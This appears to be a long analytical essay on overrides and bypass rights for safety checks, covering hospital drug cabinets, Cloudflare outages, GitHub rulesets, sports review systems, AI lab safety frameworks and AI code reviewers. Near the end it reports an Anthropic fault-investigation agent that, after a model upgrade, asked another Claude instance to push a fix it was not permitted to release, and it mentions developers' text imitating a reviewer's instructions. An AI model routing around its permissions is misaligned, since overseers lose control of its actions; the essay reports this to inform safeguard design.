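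Vaught had not needed the override, because a pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier and the cabinet would have released it to anyone who searched for midazolam.

Vaught told the state nursing board that "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day". She said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays caused by an upgrade of its records system, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. She also said that caring for this one patient had taken at least 20 overrides in three days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*.

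Vaught had an obvious interest in saying so, and Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied it. But other witnesses supported parts of her account. A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them. The hospital's medication safety officer testified to technical problems with the cabinets, according to a summary by the University of Florida (2022). There is therefore good evidence of the delays, but the evidence of how often nurses overrode the cabinets comes largely from Vaught herself.

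If she was right, the red box no longer worked as a warning, since nurses would have seen it even when fetching a bag of fluids. Nobody acted on the override count either, though twenty overrides for one patient in three days would have shown the check owner that the cabinet was failing at its ordinary job. Radiology also did not yet have the barcode scanners that could have matched the drug to the patient's order. ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict* lists further failures in the system, including that two typed letters and an override were enough to reach a paralysing drug.

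The consequences fell almost entirely on the nurse. The Tennessee Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Hearing* (2021) records the vote to revoke her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide, and acquitted her of reckless homicide, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Prosecutors had based the reckless homicide charge on the override. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", but the state didn't punish the hospital. In the Citigroup case, by contrast, regulators fined the bank for a design that let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once.

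Vaught's failure to read the label was a serious error regardless of how she obtained the vial. But when an organisation tolerates routine overrides and then treats one of them as reckless, it gives staff no usable rule about when to override.

### One exception or a new rule

After the death, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override. A group from several departments met on 19 January 2018, and the hospital completed the change on 3 March. It left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because staff need it immediately when a patient stops breathing. In November 2018, typing "RO" and using the override still opened the drawer that held it.

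Vaught's exception released one vial for one patient, while the committee's rule change altered what every nurse could do from then on. Whoever grants an exception needs to know the current facts and answer within minutes, so it should be someone close to the work, preferably not the author. A rule change affects cases that nobody in the room has seen, so the decision should belong to the check owner, who can review the whole record and take weeks to decide. The person whose work is currently blocked should have no vote on changing the rule, though they may well be the best person to propose a change.

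An exception for one person can weaken protection for everyone when the software makes changing the rule the easiest way to get it. On GitHub, people who manage a set of rules can edit it or temporarily disable it, but disabling it to release one urgent change also removes the protection from everybody else's changes. Until 2026, firms that wanted to let a particular kind of file past certain rules had to relax those rules for everyone or enforce them somewhere else. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) announced that owners can exempt specific file locations and keep the rule everywhere else.

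Pressure can also turn a temporary rule change into a lasting one, as when Citigroup loosened its trading limit in March 2020 and left it unchanged for two years. A firm that changes a rule during an emergency should set a date on which the old rule returns unless the rule's owner decides otherwise.

Cloudflare separates the powers more carefully for its written engineering standards, called the Codex. According to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, any employee with an interest and some competence in the subject can propose a standard. Increasingly broad groups comment on it, and the owner of that subject area gives final approval. The AI reviewer can then flag departures from the standard, but it blocks nothing until someone separately marks the standard as enforced. Even then, it can block only over requirements worded as "MUST". In about four months in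 2026, the reviewer flagged nearly 230,000 departures and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%.

The step between approval and enforcement gives teams time to adapt and lets Cloudflare see how often a new rule would stop sound work before it stops any. A firm can learn the same thing by running a check as a soft stop and counting the overrides. Recurring exceptions ought to feed into the same rule-making process. If engineers use the break-glass override for the same reason every week, the subject owner should probably rewrite the rule.

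### When the check itself breaks down

After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare had to reconsider whether its systems should fail open, letting traffic through, or fail closed, blocking it. On 18 November an automatic update sent a faulty file to the software that tells human visitors from bots. The software crashed, and the network dropped its customers' traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. The bot detector, a helpful extra, had in effect failed closed and taken down the websites it served. Cloudflare concludes in *Code Orange* (2025) that the network should have fallen back on safe defaults and let traffic through with a cruder classification.

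The second outage, on 5 December, began when engineers used an emergency control. Cloudflare (2025) explains that they were rolling out protection against a newly discovered vulnerability when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They didn't need the tool, so they switched it off with a "killswitch", which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of that type. Doing so triggered an error that had been in the code for years, and within about a minute Cloudflare was returning error pages for customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. Engineers reversed the change, and service returned about 25 minutes after the outage began.

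The engineers had been releasing the main change gradually, while the killswitch acted on every server within seconds. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but this wasn't one, and a gradual release would probably have exposed the error while it affected few customers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports killswitches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail.

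Cloudflare's emergency procedures for staff performed badly in both outages. These "break glass" procedures let certain people raise their own access rights to deal with a severe incident, but security systems still kept engineers from the tools they needed, and some of the internal systems that would have helped were down. Customers had a similar problem in November, when those who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings because Cloudflare's login page relied on one of the services that had failed.

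By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished its repairs. Only a handful of people had been able to use the emergency routes, which reached few tools, so the company opened them to more staff and built backup access to 18 important services. On 7 April more than 200 people practised using them. These routes have the opposite problem to Vanderbilt's override, because staff use them so rarely that faults go unnoticed and people forget the steps. Drills can keep an override working without making its use a habit.

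Cloudflare also changed what happens when a component receives data it can't use. The component now keeps the last version that worked, which engineers call failing stale. If it has no such version, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service would be better than none. Similarly, the AI code reviewer switches to an older model of the same family if the usual one is unavailable.

When the AI reviewer is offline on a Friday evening, the firm's check should fail open, letting changes through unreviewed. About 1% of all changes would cause a serious fault, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, so letting one change through unreviewed costs an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $20,000, or $180. Holding it until Monday costs perhaps $500, the same as a false stop. The firm is still right to block changes that the reviewer has flagged, because a flag raises the chance of a fault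 from the 1% for an unreviewed change to 15%.

For changes that could permanently delete customer data, where a fault costs $2 million, the same calculation gives $18,000, so those changes should wait for the reviewer or for a person. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer breaks down by accident. If an engineer can make it crash, for example by submitting an enormous change, failing open lets that engineer bypass the review.

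### Administrators who exempt themselves

Whoever sets up a check usually decides who can bypass it. On GitHub, organisation owners or repository administrators choose which people and teams have bypass rights, and branch protections exempt administrators by default.

For years administrators could override those protections without noticing, because GitHub's website by default pushed their edits to protected files straight through without a notice that they were bypassing a rule (GitHub, 2023). Since April 2023 the site has suggested a separate branch first and shown a notice to administrators who still choose to edit directly, which works something like a soft stop.

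Some later changes have made exemptions less visible. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes a new exemption that silently skips the rules, whereas the standard bypass is an emergency measure that a person must choose and that leaves prominent traces for auditors. GitHub recommends the exemption for trusted automation that handles large volumes of work, such as software that moves thousands of files between systems. This is sensible, because an alert for each file would make the few important alerts hard to find. But an owner can also grant the exemption to a whole team or role, and then no record shows how often the rules would have blocked its members.

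GitHub's *Push protection exemptions from repository settings* (2026) describes a change in how people can be exempted from push protection, which stops them from submitting passwords and other secrets along with their code. Previously, only those who managed security settings for a whole organisation or enterprise could grant exemptions. Now people can do so in the settings of a single repository. When an exempt person submits a secret, the system skips the check and creates no bypass request. A firm that counted only bypass requests therefore couldn't distinguish that person from someone who never submitted secrets.

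In May 2026 GitHub (2026) also began letting owners give bypass rights to a named individual. Previously, they had to create a team or role. The change avoids one-person teams, which can later gain members, but it also makes it easier to grant bypass rights as a favour. The same update let repository administrators rename a branch covered by organisation-wide rules, but only if every such rule would still apply under the new name. This condition stops administrators from escaping a rule by renaming the branch.

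The option that applies branch protections to administrators is worth turning on because it makes them take a deliberate step before they break a rule. It doesn't stop them, since a repository administrator can turn it off. Organisation-wide rules are harder to escape because repository administrators can't edit them, though the organisation's owners can.

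## When the flagged work belongs to a senior person

Suppose the AI reviewer blocks a change written by the firm's head of engineering. He designed the database, so he may well have information that the model lacks. The platform team that owns the reviewer reports to him, so he could have the block removed, much as a GitHub administrator can switch off a branch protection rule. The on-call colleague who would hear his appeal hopes for a promotion that the head of engineering will decide.

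If a senior person makes fewer mistakes than other people, a larger share of the flags on his work will be wrong, which is a reason for leniency. But he has power over the check and over the colleague, and his changes are likely to be bigger and his faults more damaging, which are reasons to be stricter. Rank can also suppress a correct objection, as it may have done at Überlingen, where the copilot who spoke up was correcting his company's chief pilot.

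Whether the firm should bind him depends partly on how experts behave once a machine can overrule them. Professional sport is a good place to study this because cameras can establish the right answer and the officials can't switch the system off.

### How umpires respond to being overruled

Tennis players first gained the right to challenge line calls at a top men's tournament in March 2006. Hawk-Eye settles each challenge, using linked cameras to reconstruct the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Some tournaments had already used the cameras for television and record-keeping, so researchers have data from before the umpires could be overruled. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (2024), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues compared umpires' first calls in 109 men's matches without challenges and 589 with them, covering about 474,000 bounces.

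The clearest change was in the kind of mistake umpires made. Under review, their error rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and fell for balls just inside it. Umpires called more of the closest balls in, 49.0% compared with 42.8% before.

A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to put right than a wrong "in" call under the rules of tennis. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge ends the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if a challenge succeeds, the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, often while the players and crowd complain. An umpire who wants to avoid this will call more doubtful balls in. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do so.

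In a February 2025 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that being overruled led umpires to care 37% more about wrong "out" calls. This depended on a model of how umpires ration their attention, and the researchers dropped the estimate from the main text of a 2026 revision. The shift in calls is much better established than the 37% figure.

The revision instead counts errors per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line:

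| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With review, umpire's first call | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With review, after challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Umpires' first calls were slightly more accurate when a machine could correct them. After adjusting for differences between the matches, though, the improvement was small enough to be chance. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, their mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

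The table also shows why a firm can't work out a check's value by running it over last year's work. If umpires had kept calling as they did before 2006, challenges would have left 10.20 errors per 100 close calls. Umpires changed how they called, and the actual figure was 9.02. That change made review more valuable, but it also left more balls wrongly called in than the earlier calling pattern would predict. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change would have made review less valuable if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much damage as a wrong "out" call.

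The one hint about seniority is that better umpires may adjust less. Tournaments reward good umpires with matches in the later rounds, and the researchers found no significant shift at any distance from the line in quarterfinals, semifinals and finals. But the later rounds have fewer matches and different stakes, and the researchers didn't formally test the difference between early and late rounds.

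Major League Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind the plate judges whether it crossed the strike zone, and calls it a strike if so and a ball if not. The batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately appeal to a camera system, whose ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire's call stands. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, an Associated Press report on the full season, lists 10,557 challenges, of which 5,686 succeeded. That 54% isn't the umpires' error rate, because players challenge only a small share of calls and choose ones they think are wrong.

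Among umpires with more than 100 challenged calls, the share of those calls reversed ranged from 42% to 66%, and long-serving umpires were reversed too. Jacobs (2026), in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time*, describes a game in which the system reversed C.B. Bucknor, a veteran umpire, on six of eight challenges while the crowd cheered. An independent site had already ranked Bucknor last among the league's umpires over the previous five years.

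Dave Roberts, who manages the Los Angeles Dodgers, thinks the embarrassment helps. "No one wants to be embarrassed, and so they bear down more", he said in a radio interview quoted in CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. The data support only part of this. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026, separately measuring where umpires draw the boundary of the zone and how sharply their calls change from ball to strike as pitches cross it. In 2026 the boundary moved towards the automated zone by more than the previous 11 seasons would have predicted, but the sharpness stayed on its existing trend. So umpires seem to have moved the boundary without getting noticeably better at judging which side of it a pitch was on.

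The umpires' errors shifted in the same way. On the most common type of fastball, they had called strikes on 41.9% of pitches just outside the automated zone, and in 2026 this fell to 25.0%. Their error rate on these fastballs just inside the zone stayed at about 15%. On changeups, a slower pitch, the error rate inside the zone rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. The league introduced its new definition of the zone in the same season as the challenges. Lee and colleagues adjust for this, but they can't fully separate the two effects.

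After the system reversed a single call, ruling that the umpire's zone was too small at one edge, the umpire called a larger zone there for the rest of the game. When the system ruled that the zone was too large, the response was weaker and statistically uncertain. Neither effect was detectable by the umpire's next game, although the data can't rule out a small one.

If the head of engineering responds to the check as umpires do, he will adjust his work to satisfy whatever it measures and avoid the mistakes that embarrass him most. This is harmless in baseball, because the camera's ruling defines a strike. But an AI reviewer that is wrong five out of six times it blocks a change is a much worse standard to work to. An author who learns to satisfy it may produce changes that pass easily but are no safer, and the firm would notice only by looking at the faults that reach its customers.

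### Experts and good advice

Umpires have to accept the ruling, but a senior person who receives only a warning can ignore it, and there is some evidence that experts ignore too much advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and measured how far they moved towards it. Moving 50% of the way is usually the best use of a single stranger's estimate, but in earlier research people moved only 30% to 35%.

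In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, which was almost exactly right. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, and 30% when they attributed it to other people. This preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for work also showed a weaker preference. They relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

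The photograph experiment counts against the assumption that experienced people give warnings the weight they deserve. It doesn't prove that experts are bad at judging advice, because the advice in that task was excellent and anyone who discounted it was bound to do worse. When 50 of every 59 flags are wrong, discounting them is often sensible, but an expert who does so habitually risks dismissing the nine that are right. The firm needs to measure whether its senior staff heed correct warnings more often than incorrect ones, as it would for anyone else.

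### Who should see the finding first

A senior person usually has more reputation to lose than a junior one, and a manager who has defended a change in public may find it hard to back down. One proposed rule is therefore to show findings privately first to the person whose work was flagged, whereas umpires learn of their mistakes in front of a crowd. A 2016 dispute among psychologists shows the rule's appeal and its weakness.

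Statcheck, a program developed at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, reads the statistics in a paper and recalculates the p-value, a standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. It flags the paper if the reported p-value doesn't match. Chris Hartgerink, then a doctoral student at Tilburg, ran it on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted a report on each to PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published research. According to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies*, he posted reports even on papers with no errors, and an email alerted the authors. His earlier research suggested that about half of psychology papers contained at least one such error, and that one in eight had an error that affected a statistical conclusion.

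Statcheck's reports were advisory flags, in the terms used for software checks, and had no formal power over any paper. But publicity gave them force anyway, and some authors "felt denounced", according to the publisher PsychOpen.

The German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) objected that authors hadn't known about the screening and couldn't check or respond to the findings before they were published. The society wanted authors to have that chance, and wanted nobody to use the program until its error rates were clear. Entries that proved mistaken were also difficult to remove.

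Some of the flags were false positives. Researchers often correct p-values for good reasons, such as having run many tests at once, and *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) argues that the program can't handle corrected values and is likely to flag them as errors. In a letter to the society, Hartgerink (2016) acknowledged a separate fault: the program had misread one type of statistic in 151 of 50,845 papers. He was rescanning the papers with a newer version and would post corrected reports. He also noted that one author whose paper had contained real errors called the report a "great service".

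The developers, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, gave a strong reply on privacy in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They wrote that contacting authors directly about errors had not led to any documented corrections. If that experience is typical, telling authors privately is courteous but doesn't get errors corrected.

Journals then began running the check before publication. From the start of 2017, PsychOpen ran statcheck on every research article it had accepted and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* covers more than 7,000 articles and compares two psychology journals that used the program during peer review with two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. The journals weren't chosen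 at random, so the ones that adopted statcheck may have been stricter about statistics in other ways.

The two experiences are consistent if authors respond to a finding when they still need something. An author whose paper is already published loses nothing by ignoring a private email, while one awaiting publication has a strong reason to fix the error. So the evidence for showing a finding to the author before making it public is decent, provided that the work can't proceed in the meantime. It doesn't show that privacy itself improves the corrections, since nobody tested the same gate both privately and publicly.

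The head of engineering should see the reviewer's objection before his colleagues do, while his change stays blocked. A public list of blocked authors would encourage him to defend his reputation instead of examining the fault. But he shouldn't be the only person who can find out about the objection, so the firm can record the finding where he can't edit it and let someone outside his department read it.

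### Exempting rank

Some organisations use seniority to decide whose work needs a check. In March 2026 Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Amazon already reviewed code, but it had not required a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

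The reasons come from internal documents that the Financial Times obtained. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote to staff that the availability of the company's site and related infrastructure "has not been good recently". A briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Its list of causes included new uses of generative AI for which the company hadn't fully established good practices and safeguards. These reasons explain why Amazon wanted more checking, but not why seniority should decide who needs it.

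The rule, as reported, makes senior engineers the reviewers of other people's work but doesn't require additional approval for their own AI-assisted changes. Making them reviewers is sensible if they are better at spotting faults. The argument for exempting them is that a senior engineer can inspect what an AI tool wrote for her as well as she can inspect what it wrote for a junior colleague. But she asked for the change, has already decided what it should do, and wants to finish, and unlike her colleague's change, hers gets no second reviewer.

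At the software firm, exempting senior staff from the AI reviewer would save money only if they caused serious faults in less than about 0.14% of their changes, a seventh of the firm's average. Suppose they write 300 of the 1,000 changes a week and their fault rate is 0.5%, half the average. The reviewer would catch about 1.35 of their faults a week and make about 15 false stops. At $20,000 a fault and $500 a false stop, exempting them would save about $7,500 a week and cost $27,000.

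A title can't establish that a senior person rarely makes serious faults, and even a good record takes a long time to do so. If someone submits 2,100 changes without a serious fault, we can be about 95% confident that their true rate is below 0.14%. An engineer who submits ten changes a week would need four years to build that record. This assumes that a senior person's faults do as much harm as anyone else's. If they do twice as much, the required rate halves and the wait doubles.

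Baseball adds some evidence about how people judge the work of eminent people. Lee and colleagues sorted players by how many times they had been selected for the All-Star Game, an annual match between the league's best players. Before 2026, umpires generally favoured the most honoured players, giving batters a smaller strike zone and pitchers a larger one. In 2026, when players could appeal to a system that does not take reputation into account, the gaps narrowed. The evidence is clearer for batters than for pitchers, and the new strike zone could explain part of the narrowing. Umpires still called a larger zone when the batter was close to earning a free walk to first base and a smaller one when he was close to striking out.

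Human code reviewers may well do the same for a famous colleague. If so, a firm that relies on them already has a lenient threshold for senior people without having chosen it. The baseball result moderately supports using the same threshold for every rank. This evidence is indirect because the stars benefited from the calls rather than making them.

The best objection to applying the same check to senior people is that they have information the check lacks, which a uniform rule wastes. Almog and colleagues cite research on Zalando, an online fashion retailer whose category managers can suggest discounts based on their knowledge of trends. Some of the managers' interventions helped, but poor ones, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence and other biases, cancelled out the gains. The researchers estimated that an algorithm that predicted and blocked the poor interventions could recover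 those gains. A firm can use an expert's knowledge without exempting the expert from the check. It can let the head of engineering appeal, as any engineer may, by citing a fact the reviewer didn't have.

### Treating rank as a risk

Auditors start from the opposite assumption to the one behind Amazon's reported rule. International Standard on Auditing 240, which sets out their duties concerning fraud, treats "management override of controls" as a significant risk at every company, because managers can falsify records by bypassing controls that otherwise work well. For example, a control that stops a clerk from paying an invoice twice may not stop a finance director from telling the clerk to enter false figures.

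Auditors must do certain tests at every company, whether or not they suspect anyone. They test journal entries, look for bias in management's estimates, and ask for the business reason behind large transactions outside the company's normal activity. These tests are much easier to carry out because auditors don't have to accuse anyone or decide that the managers are dishonest.

The software firm could copy this by having someone outside engineering look each quarter at edits to the reviewer's rules, new exemptions, and findings whose severity someone lowered by hand. This wouldn't stop the head of engineering from switching off the reviewer on Friday night, but he would know that someone he doesn't manage would ask why.

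The accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, shows why it matters whom the checker reports to. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated profits. The staff had doubts about the entries, but they answered to him. So did the internal auditors who found the entries in 2002, and he asked their head, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the work. She went to the board's audit committee instead. In June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had misstated about $3.8 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy the following month.

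The same problem can undo an appeal. When a colleague on call who approved 90% of the sound requests and 15% of the harmful ones heard the appeals, each flag cost the firm about $363, including the colleague's time, compared with $425 for a hard stop. Suppose that a colleague whose promotion depends on the author approves 95% of the sound requests and half of the harmful ones. The cost per flag rises to:

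0.15 × 0.25 × 20,000 + 0.85 × 0.24 × 500 + 19 = $871

The firm would do better with no appeals. Since the approval rates are invented, the calculation shows only that a little deference can do a lot of harm. The colleague need not be a coward to defer, because it is often reasonable to assume that the head of engineering knows what he is doing.

Hearing appeals outside the reporting line is the least tested of the rules here. The case for it rests on the conflict of interest when subordinates judge a senior person's work, and on scandals such as WorldCom, which don't show how often subordinates approve things they shouldn't or how often an outsider would do better. An outsider may also know less about the database. A reasonable compromise is for a senior engineer from another department to hear the appeal, and for the firm to compare that engineer's decisions with the faults that follow.

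### The head of an AI laboratory

Almost nobody in an organisation is outside the reporting line of the person at the top. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have had to address this in their safety frameworks, the published policies on what they will do if tests show that a model is dangerous. The tests are the check, and the person who may want to proceed is often the chief executive.

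Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A safety and security committee of the board can review decisions and ask for information, and the board may reverse a decision. The framework doesn't require the committee's approval for release. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information.

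The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If a model needs stronger safeguards than the company can put in place immediately, the two may approve interim measures that offer the same level of assurance. Before going ahead, the company must share its decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Both companies revise these policies often, so the powers may have changed since.

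| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts |
| Role of the board | Can review and reverse | Learns of the decision before the company goes ahead |

In both cases the check binds everyone except the people with the strongest reason to proceed. This is defensible, since someone has to be able to decide when the tests are wrong, and a chief executive knows things about the company that an evaluator doesn't. A second signature from the Responsible Scaling Officer helps only to the extent that the officer can refuse without fear of losing the job. Outside experts can object more freely, but they have no vote.

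A board can do more if it hears about a decision before it takes effect than if it can only review the decision later. A board that hears on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday can ask to see the test results, but after the release it has to argue for withdrawing a product that customers already use. The company can still take a model off its own servers within hours. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't get them back, so the board can no longer reverse the release.

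## AI reviewers with the power to block

The chief executive of an AI laboratory decides on a release a few times a year, while engineers submit changes all day. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI models check every one of those changes. Some models only comment, but others can block an engineer's change or cut off a researcher's experiment. Staff encounter these blocking models far more often than they encounter a safety framework.

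### What changes when the check uses judgement

A fixed rule checks only the conditions its writer thought of. If a firm forbids deleting database tables during the day, the rule stops an engineer even when a customer has requested the deletion in writing. An AI reviewer can read the customer's request along with the change and allow the deletion. It can also object to a deletion that breaks no rule but that nobody requested.

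This flexibility means that wording can sway the verdict, which cannot happen with a rule about the time of day. A developer who describes a change as urgent and already tested may get a more lenient review than one who describes the same change plainly. Cloudflare had to stop developers' descriptions from imitating the reviewer's own instructions.

A model's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited the check. A platform team that tightens a fixed rule can compare the old version with the new one, but when a supplier updates a model, the team's instructions stay the same and only the verdicts differ. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an unexpected change in an agent that investigates faults in live systems. The agent could read logs, write documents and post in company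 channels, but couldn't release a fix. After a model upgrade, without being told to, it wrote to another instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, which could write code, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that limits should cover what an agent can reach and do, not what its instructions tell it or what people believe the model can do.

That agent's job was to investigate faults, not to review code, so the episode is only indirect evidence about reviewers. But suppose an update to the software firm's reviewer moves its weak spot from database changes to login code, while it still catches nine faults in ten overall. Engineers who had learned to read database changes with extra care would now be looking in the wrong place. The firm should treat a new model version as a rule change that the check owner has to approve, and should first run it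 on stored changes already known to be sound or faulty. Cloudflare's fallback to an older model also changes the check for as long as it lasts.

### When a finding is worth raising

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an AI reviewer that reads every code change its engineers propose. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This one can search the whole codebase and run the code. When the team gave a GPT-5 model those abilities, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

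The team wanted the reviewer to raise a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right, *S* what a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of a person verifying it, and *F* the damage done by a false alarm. The value of raising it is:

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

A finding can be correct and still have negative value. The team's example is a spelling mistake in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, where *S* is close to zero but the author still has to read the message.

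This formula compares commenting with saying nothing, while the blocking condition for hospital alerts compares a block with a warning. Using the costs from the Friday example, suppose the firm's reviewer is right about half the time on a certain kind of fault. Verifying a finding takes 15 minutes, or $25. Authors who see a comment withdraw half of the faulty changes, so *S* is half of what the fault would cost. They also withdraw a fifth of the sound changes, and each of those withdrawals costs $500, so *F* is $100. A comment pays for itself if the fault would cost more than $300, and a block is better than a comment only if the fault would cost more than $800. For faults between those two figures, the reviewer should comment and leave the decision to the author.

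Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall and accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more. They argue that defences often fail because they are impractical, and that people bypass a system that is slow or noisy. The checks that OpenAI uses while training its models to write code put recall first. They can be over-sensitive because their false alarms don't try anyone's patience. Teams can also shift the balance through written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many findings as possible.

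Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

The reviewer's precision could be higher or lower than 52.7%. Authors may edit sound code because agreeing takes less time than arguing, especially when Codex makes the edit, and they may leave real faults for later. The seven-point gap between human and AI code could arise because the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or because people are less inclined to fix code they didn't write. A better sign is that the team saw fewer changes needing repair after release, but it gave no figure, and OpenAI's coding models were improving over the same period.

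### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the reviewer can miss the same faults that Codex missed when writing the code. Those are usually the only faults that reach review. For example, if the model has no information that a library function misbehaves on an empty table, it will write code with that fault and then approve it.

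In the Friday example, the reviewer catches nine of the ten serious faults each week. Suppose an AI agent now writes the changes, and three of the ten faults come from gaps in knowledge that the reviewer shares. The reviewer can catch only the other seven, and at its usual 90% rate it catches 6.3 of them, so 3.7 faults a week get through instead of one. A second reviewer built on the same model barely helps, because it misses the same three faults. Together the two let through a little over three faults a week, compared with one every ten weeks if their misses were independent.

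Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known faults a new AI reviewer recovered as they varied its compute. An earlier reviewing model had found these faults and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults, and more compute mainly reduced false alarms. A firm could therefore use little compute on the first pass and much more before allowing any finding to block code. But the reviewer consistently recovered more faults in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced its compute.

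Shared blind spots would produce this result, though the faults in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find. The test is also likely to understate the problem, because it included only faults that an earlier OpenAI model had already detected. A fault that all of these models overlook couldn't appear in it. The team's routine monitoring has the same weakness. It compares how often the reviewer raises useful findings on human and AI code, and so far the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both, but this comparison can't count faults that the writer and the reviewer both miss.

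Clinton is more confident about Anthropic's arrangement, in which several agents review each change, each for one narrow concern. He argues that they don't share biases and blind spots and that one can catch another's mistake, but he offers no measurements. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and Clinton also describes it as the company's primary reviewer. Separate agents do guard against some failures. An agent that looks only at access rights won't get distracted by naming, and a malicious instruction hidden in the code may mislead one agent but not the rest. However, dividing the review among agents doesn't supply a fact that the model never learned. Separate jobs also didn't stop the prescriber, pharmacist and nurse in Saudi Arabia from all dismissing the same allergy alert.

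A reviewing model is therefore best paired with a check that makes different mistakes. Anthropic also runs conventional scanning tools, which apply fixed tests, and OpenAI's reviewer can run the code and check the result. A person who knows why the database is designed the way it is can also fill this role if they read the change.

### From comments to blocks

The reviewer that OpenAI described in 2025 was advisory, but by September 2026 the company also had a binding one. *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), Four Signals' summary of a report by the technology site The New Stack, describes an automated security review that covers every engineer's changes and can block a merge without human intervention. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI and one of Trębacz's co-authors, argues that this shifts people's attention from reading finished code to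 earlier discussions of its purpose and design.

Security is a reasonable place to start letting AI reviewers block changes. The engineer on Friday knows more than the reviewer about why she needs the change, but she probably knows less about how an attacker could exploit it. If so, her insistence that the change is safe is weak evidence that it is.

Four Signals' summary doesn't cover who can lift a block or how long that takes. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes Codex checking changes and helping developers fix faults before release, but he doesn't mention blocks or appeals. He advises other organisations to start with a read-only scan and have a person make every decision. As their confidence grows, they can move on to advisory comments on proposed changes, and later let the system close narrowly defined false alarms by itself.

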